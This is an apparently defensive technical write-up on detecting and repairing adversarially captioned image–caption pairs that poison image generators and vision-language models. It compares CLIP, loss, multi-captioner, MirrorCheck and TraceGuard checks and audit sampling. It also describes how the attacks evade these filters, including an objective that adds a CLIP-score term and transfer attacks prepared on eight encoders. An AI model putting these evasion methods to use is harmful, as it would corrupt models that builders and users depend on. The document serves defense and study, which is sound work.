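Moving last helps a defender less against a saboteur than the work on faces and art suggests. A saboteur's alteration needs to work only once, on the captioner in use when a model is trained, while someone hiding from face recognition needs theirs to defeat every future model. Recaptioning the images later can repair the dataset, but not a generator that has already learned from the false captions. A saboteur can also keep publishing new pictures prepared for newer captioners, and earlier tests on closed captioners showed that a new model version isn't reliably harder to fool.

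The builder therefore benefits from acting after the attacker only until training starts. That favors storing the original images, captioning them shortly before the training run, and not announcing the treatment in advance. Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the defense and its settings, which is right for a stress test, but most outsiders would know less. Secrecy also has limits, because images prepared to withstand JPEG compression still produced the false caption 42% of the time after blur and 63% after noise.

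## Checking image–caption pairs before training

A builder can check whether each caption matches its picture. A person can see at a glance the mismatches this attack produces, such as a caption that describes a cat paired with a picture of a statue. Automatic checks can detect them too, but most work from the same altered pixels that misled the captioner, so an attacker can often mislead both at once.

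### Four automatic filters

Wu and colleagues tested four filters on image–caption pairs with false captions from CogVLM. They set each filter so that it removed 5% of good pairs, then counted how many pairs with false captions it removed.

The image-quality filter used a model that rates how good a picture looks, since altering the pixels might make the picture look worse. The caption-quality filter used BLEU, a score based on shared runs of words, to compare each caption with a collection of good ones. Of the other two filters, one removed the pairs with the highest training loss and the other removed those with the lowest CLIP scores. The last column shows how many of 125 false pairs each filter would leave in the training set.

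| Filter | Attack | False pairs removed | False pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Basic | 6% | 117 |
| Caption quality | Basic | 1% | 124 |
| Training loss | Basic | 45% | 69 |
| CLIP score | Basic | 100% | 0 |
| CLIP score | Prepared for this filter | 6% | 117 |
| CLIP score | Black-box | 13% | 109 |

At this setting, a filter that removed pairs at random would also catch 5% of the false ones. The image-quality filter therefore did almost nothing, and doubling the perturbation budget did not make it effective. The caption-quality filter did worse than chance, because a misled captioner still writes good sentences.

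The loss filter caught nearly half of the false pairs, which isn't enough. In the dose experiments, 50 false pairs made the generator fail 82% of the time, so the 69 that the filter missed would still make it fail most of the time. Wu and colleagues also expect that many of the good pairs the filter discards would show new or unusual subjects, which are often the most useful ones for a new training run.

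The loss filter has the advantage that if an attacker lowered the loss of a false pair by making the generator detect a cat too, the generator would learn almost nothing false from that pair. There may be other ways around the filter, and Wu and colleagues report no attack designed to evade it.

### Why the CLIP filter fails

The CLIP filter caught every false pair from the basic attack because that attack targeted only CogVLM's encoder. CLIP's encoder evidently still encoded the image as a statue, so the caption about a cat got a low score.

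To get past the filter, Wu and colleagues gave the search a second goal. Leaving out the part that handles JPEG compression, the objective becomes

minimise Dist(φ(x_r + δ), φ(x_t)) − α × sim(x_r + δ, C_t), subject to |δ| < ε

Here C_t is the captioner's ordinary caption for the cat photograph, sim is the CLIP score, and α sets the weight of the second goal. The attack now searches for one small change that makes the captioner's features resemble those of a cat and also makes CLIP match the picture with a caption about a cat. The filter's removal rate fell from 100% to 6%, about the rate expected by chance.

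This test assumed that the attacker knew the filter, but the black-box images got past it without being designed to. This is probably because the eight encoders used to prepare them are all CLIP-type models, so if all eight encode an image as a cat, the filter probably will too. One of the eight was a SigLIP model, so switching the filter from CLIP to SigLIP might not help much. A scoring model with a very different encoder, or one that the builder has trained privately, is more likely to catch these images.

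If the untested shared-encoder argument is right, the filter protects a vision-language model better when both use the same frozen CLIP encoder, because the pairs that get through do that model little harm. Image generators usually don't get this extra protection.

### The price of false alarms

Suppose a set of 500,000 pairs contains 500 false ones. A filter with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 25,000 good pairs, so even if it catches all 500 false ones, only about one flagged pair in 51 is false.

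Most builders can do without 5% of their data, but they don't have to discard the flagged pairs. A second caption for every flagged pair would cost about $15 in total at Azure's 2025 price. A person checking each pair for five seconds would need about 35 hours.

Adding weak filters increases the number of false alarms. If all four filters raised false alarms independently, together they would flag about 19% of the good pairs. The image-quality and caption-quality filters would contribute about half of those false alarms and catch almost nothing that the other two missed. They may be worth running for other reasons, but not as a defense against this attack.

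### Using several captioners

A builder can also have several captioners describe each picture, though how much this helps depends on how the builder then uses the captions. Wu and colleagues copied Nvidia's SANA method, with LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM as the captioners, and tested it on pictures prepared to raise the CLIP score.

| Rule for choosing the caption | Mislabel rate | Poison success rate |
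|---|---|---|
| Keep the caption with the highest CLIP score | 99% | 84% |
| Pick one at random, with CLIP scores as weights | 38% | 60% |
| Keep the pair only if the captioners agree | Not tested | Not tested |

Picking the best-scoring caption helps the attacker. The altered picture scores highest with a caption about a cat, so if even one of the three captioners writes that caption, it is picked. Adding captioners under this rule gives the attacker more chances.

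Random choice lowered the mislabel rate to 38%, close to the one in three expected if only one captioner were fooled. But the generator still failed on the attacked concepts 60% of the time.

Requiring agreement should work much better against these particular pictures. A 38% chance of picking a false caption means that, on average, at most about 1.1 of the three captioners wrote one for each picture. At least one captioner wrote a false caption for 99% of the pictures, so two or more could have done so for at most about 15%. A builder who kept only pairs on which all three captioners agreed would therefore have rejected at least 85% of these pictures.

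The black-box images are harder to reject. They fooled LLaVA 73% of the time, BLIP-3 81% and CogVLM 19%. If these rates come from the same pictures, they limit what agreement can achieve:

- LLaVA and BLIP-3 must both have been fooled by at least 54% of the pictures, so agreement between those two is weak evidence that a caption is true.
- All three can have been fooled by at most 19%, because CogVLM resisted the rest.
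- A majority vote would accept the false description at least 54% of the time, which is far worse than using CogVLM alone.

How the captioners' encoders differ matters much more than how many captioners there are. CogVLM probably resisted the attack because its encoder was trained differently. Captioners with different names and language models can still have closely related encoders, and then they tend to make the same mistake. Before paying for a second captioner, the builder should find out which encoder it uses. That may be impossible for a closed captioner, but the builder can test whether pictures that fool the first captioner also fool the second.

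An attacker who knows both captioners can make pictures designed to fool both encoders, so agreement doesn't rule out a false caption. Comparing captions also produces false alarms, since one captioner may write "bird" and the other "sparrow". The builder should therefore compare main subjects rather than whole sentences, and should first measure how often the captioners disagree about a few hundred ordinary pictures.

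### Redrawing the picture from its caption

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, turn the caption back into a picture. An image generator draws what the caption describes, and one or more encoders then compare the drawing with the original. If the caption for a statue describes a cat, the drawing shows a cat, and its features should differ from those of the statue. The similarity score is the average over n encoders:

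S = (1/n) × Σₖ sim(φₖ(x), φₖ(G(t)))

Here x is the original picture, t is its caption, G(t) is the drawing, and φₖ is the kth encoder. The method flags the picture if S falls below a threshold.

These tests did include false captions written by misled captioners. With BLIP-2 as the captioner and ten encoders, the similarity averaged 0.67 for clean pictures and about 0.4 for altered ones. Detection accuracy across three older captioners ranged from 86% to 99% for two attacks from the work that supplied Wu and colleagues' basic method. It ranged from 73% to 85% for an attack on LLaVA when it answered questions about pictures.

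But Fares and colleagues designed the method to protect a model in use. They didn't filter a training set and train on what was left. Accuracy also combines missed attacks and false alarms. They recommend choosing the threshold that best separates attacked images from clean ones. If 93% accuracy came with a 7% false alarm rate, the method would flag 35,000 of every 500,000 good pairs.

The bigger problem is that the comparison still depends on encoders that process the altered picture. The tests described here used CLIP encoders, so a picture of a statue that CLIP encodes as a cat should match a drawing of a cat. Fares and colleagues try to prevent this by choosing the generator and encoders at random for each check and adding a little noise to the encoders' weights. They report that the method works even against attackers who know about it. However, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play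 Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* points out that earlier detectors, including this one, weren't tested against the newest and strongest attacks. The obvious test would use pictures prepared on many CLIP encoders at once.

The builder also needs to trust the generator that draws the pictures. A generator trained on the same poisoned data may draw a statue when the caption mentions a cat, and the false pair would pass. A generator trained before the suspect pictures appeared would avoid this. The check also takes time. Assuming one second per drawing, 500,000 pairs would take almost six days on one graphics card.

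### Looking for patterns across the whole set

Checking image–caption pairs one at a time can miss patterns that appear only across many pairs. TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2026, looks for such patterns. A small group of false pairs can change a model only by pushing it repeatedly in the same direction, and that repetition may be visible in the data.

One of TraceGuard's six measures finds the ten pictures most similar to a given picture and calculates how closely its caption resembles theirs. The pictures most similar to an altered picture of a statue should mostly show other statues and have captions that mention them, so a caption about a cat stands out. Another measure finds similar captions and compares their pictures. Others count how often a phrase recurs in the set, or test whether deleting one phrase from a caption makes it fit better with its neighbors.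 TraceGuard combines the measures into five rankings and removes a group of pairs that rank near the top of several. It sets the size of the group from the data, so the number of false pairs doesn't have to be known in advance.

Li and colleagues compared it with other filters on 19 attacks. One of those filters, VDC, uses a vision-language model to check whether the text is consistent with the picture.

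| Filter | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The CLIP filter's average is misleading because the filter caught more than 93% of the poisoned pairs in each of six attacks but no more than 26% in any of the other 13. It caught none of the Shadowcast pairs, whose captions match what is visible in the images, while TraceGuard caught all of them.

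The 98.4% may not apply here, because none of the 19 attacks used false captions from a misled captioner, and Li and colleagues trained no image generator. TraceGuard may also miss these images because its default encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, is one of the eight that Wu and colleagues used to prepare their black-box images. An altered image of a statue should therefore have an encoding similar to a cat's. Its nearest neighbors would then be images of real cats with captions about cats, so the false pair would not stand out.

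Changing the encoder doesn't reliably solve this. Across four other encoders, TraceGuard removed anywhere from 2% to 100% of Shadowcast pairs and from 1% to 100% of pairs from another attack, BadCLIP++.

TraceGuard had other difficulties that matter for a large web collection:

- In tests that varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, it missed every poisoned pair whenever they made up less than 5% of the data. It did better in some other tests. When 600 poisoned pairs from several attacks made up 0.6% of the data, it caught 70% to 86% of them.
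- Attackers who knew the method could sometimes evade it. Rewording the text in one attack reduced the share removed from 100% to 13% without weakening the attack.
- It removed 5% to 10% of clean sets from a single source and 20% of a clean set that mixed four sources. In the mixed set, it removed 41% of the pairs from one source and 6% of those from another.

The last result means that a builder can't treat a removed pair as evidence of an attack, and that the filter could considerably change the balance of a mixed collection.

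TraceGuard took three to four hours in total to process about 590,000 pairs on Nvidia H100 cards. That is fast enough to make it practical to try on a private copy of the data with some known false pairs added.

### What people can find by looking

Altered pixels don't fool a person who compares the picture with the caption, as they can fool the automatic checks. The difficulty is finding the false pairs among all the others. If b of n pairs are false and someone examines s of them at random, the chance of including at least one false pair is about

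1 − (1 − b/n)^s

If 125 of 500,000 pairs are false, a random audit of 5,000 pairs has about a 71% chance of including at least one of them. Each pair drawn has a 99.975% chance of being good, so the chance that all 5,000 are good is about 29%. At five seconds per pair, the audit would take about seven hours.

Checking one concept at a time is much more efficient. If 125 of the 1,125 captions that mention a cat are false (11%), a random sample of 20 pairs has about a 90% chance of including at least one false caption. Checking 20 pairs for each of 100 concepts, or 2,000 pairs in total, takes less than three hours.

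The second method works because the attacker has to concentrate the false pairs on one word. Spreading them over many words would make them harder to find but weaken the attack. If a common concept has 10,000 true pairs, 125 false ones would make up only 1.2% of the total, and a sample of 20 would have about a 22% chance of including one. But by the earlier estimate, an attacker would need at least 1,000 false captions to corrupt that concept, which would raise the chance to about 85%. The attacks that a small sample misses are therefore roughly the ones least likely to succeed.

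Several things limit these sums:

- They assume that the reviewer recognizes every false pair. If the reviewer misses one in five, the 90% falls to about 84%.
- The builder has to choose which concepts to check. An attack on a shoe brand that nobody thought to list would go unnoticed, and checking 10,000 concepts would take 200,000 looks.
- A search for "cat" misses captions that mention only a kitten.
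- A partly false caption, such as an accurate description of a bench with an invented dog on it, is harder to notice than a statue captioned as a cat.

By the rule of three, an audit that finds no false captions in 5,000 random pairs is still consistent with a false rate of 0.06%, or 300 pairs in a set of 500,000. If all 300 concerned one rare concept, they could ruin what the model learns about that concept.

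A single false pair may also be an ordinary captioner error. If a captioner gets 2% of ordinary cat pictures wrong, a sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of including at least one mistake. It makes sense to look at more pairs for that concept and check whether the mistakes have the same wrong subject or come from the same source.

### An order of checks

With a small budget, a builder could do the following:

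1. Run a CLIP filter, as many builders already do, and set the low-scoring pairs aside. This stops an attacker who has prepared only for the captioner.
2. Compare the captions with the original web text where that text names a subject, and set aside the pairs that disagree.
3. Examine 20 pairs for each concept that matters, starting with rare concepts and with pictures from sources that outsiders can change.
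4. Inspect the pairs set aside in the first two steps, beginning with any that share both a concept and a source.

For most builders, the third step is probably the most worthwhile, because it takes only a few hours and no change to the pixels can defeat it.

If the builder has more money, a second captioner with a differently trained encoder should probably be the next purchase. It costs about $300 for 500,000 captions at Azure's 2025 price, and a person can quickly judge any disagreement between the two captioners. MirrorCheck and TraceGuard take more work to set up, and there is less reason to trust their published results for this attack. Before relying on any of these checks, the builder can add a few hundred altered pictures with false captions to a private copy of the data and count how many each check finds. Some of these pictures should be prepared on many encoders, because those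 are the hardest to detect.

A builder with a large budget can also train a trial model, request ten images of each important concept, and look at them. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 took Wu and colleagues 1.2 days on one A100 card. Inspecting the images tests for the harm directly, so it doesn't matter how the attacker got past the earlier checks. A trial on a small part of the data could still miss an attack that depends on the rest.

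### When a false pair turns up

When a check finds an adversarial image, the builder should look for others. Provenance records show where the image came from, and the builder should inspect everything else from that source. If the captioner described a statue as a cat, the builder should also inspect every pair whose caption mentions a cat. It also helps to search for other pictures of statues, since they may have false captions too. All of these pairs should stay out of training until the inspection is finished.

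Removing only the pairs a filter flags may not stop an attack. Against one attack that Li and colleagues tested, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack worked as well as before. In a separate run, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time when only the detected pairs were removed, compared with under 2% when every poisoned pair was removed.

Next, the builder can re-caption the affected pictures using a captioner with a different encoder, since the original would probably repeat the false caption. A person should check the new captions. A corrected pair is as good as any other for training an image generator, but dropping the picture may be safer for a vision-language model, because a picture that the model misreads is clean-label poison even when its caption is correct.

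The dataset needs no further repair if training hasn't started, but if a model has already learned from the false pairs, the builder has to either retrain or patch it.

Retraining from a version of the model saved before the false pairs entered training is more reliable. This is practical for a fine-tuned model. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took 1.2 to 9.3 days on one A100 card, depending on the generator. For a large model trained from scratch, it could mean repeating the whole run.

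A patch, a short period of further training on correct data, takes less compute but is less certain to work. In the Nightshade experiments, 200,000 randomly chosen clean pairs barely reduced the damage. Correct pairs that all show the attacked concept should work better because they directly contradict the false ones, but the builder would have to test this. Repair methods for CLIP-type models also have a mixed record. When Li and colleagues tried one called CleanCLIP on eight attacks, it reduced the success rate of one by 92 percentage points and that of the other seven by 15 points or less.

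Whichever repair the builder chooses, they should test the repaired model in the same way as the damaged one. For a generator, they should request images of the attacked concept, the visible concept and several related ones, and have a person look at the results. A classifier such as CLIP can count the failures faster but misses some of the damage.
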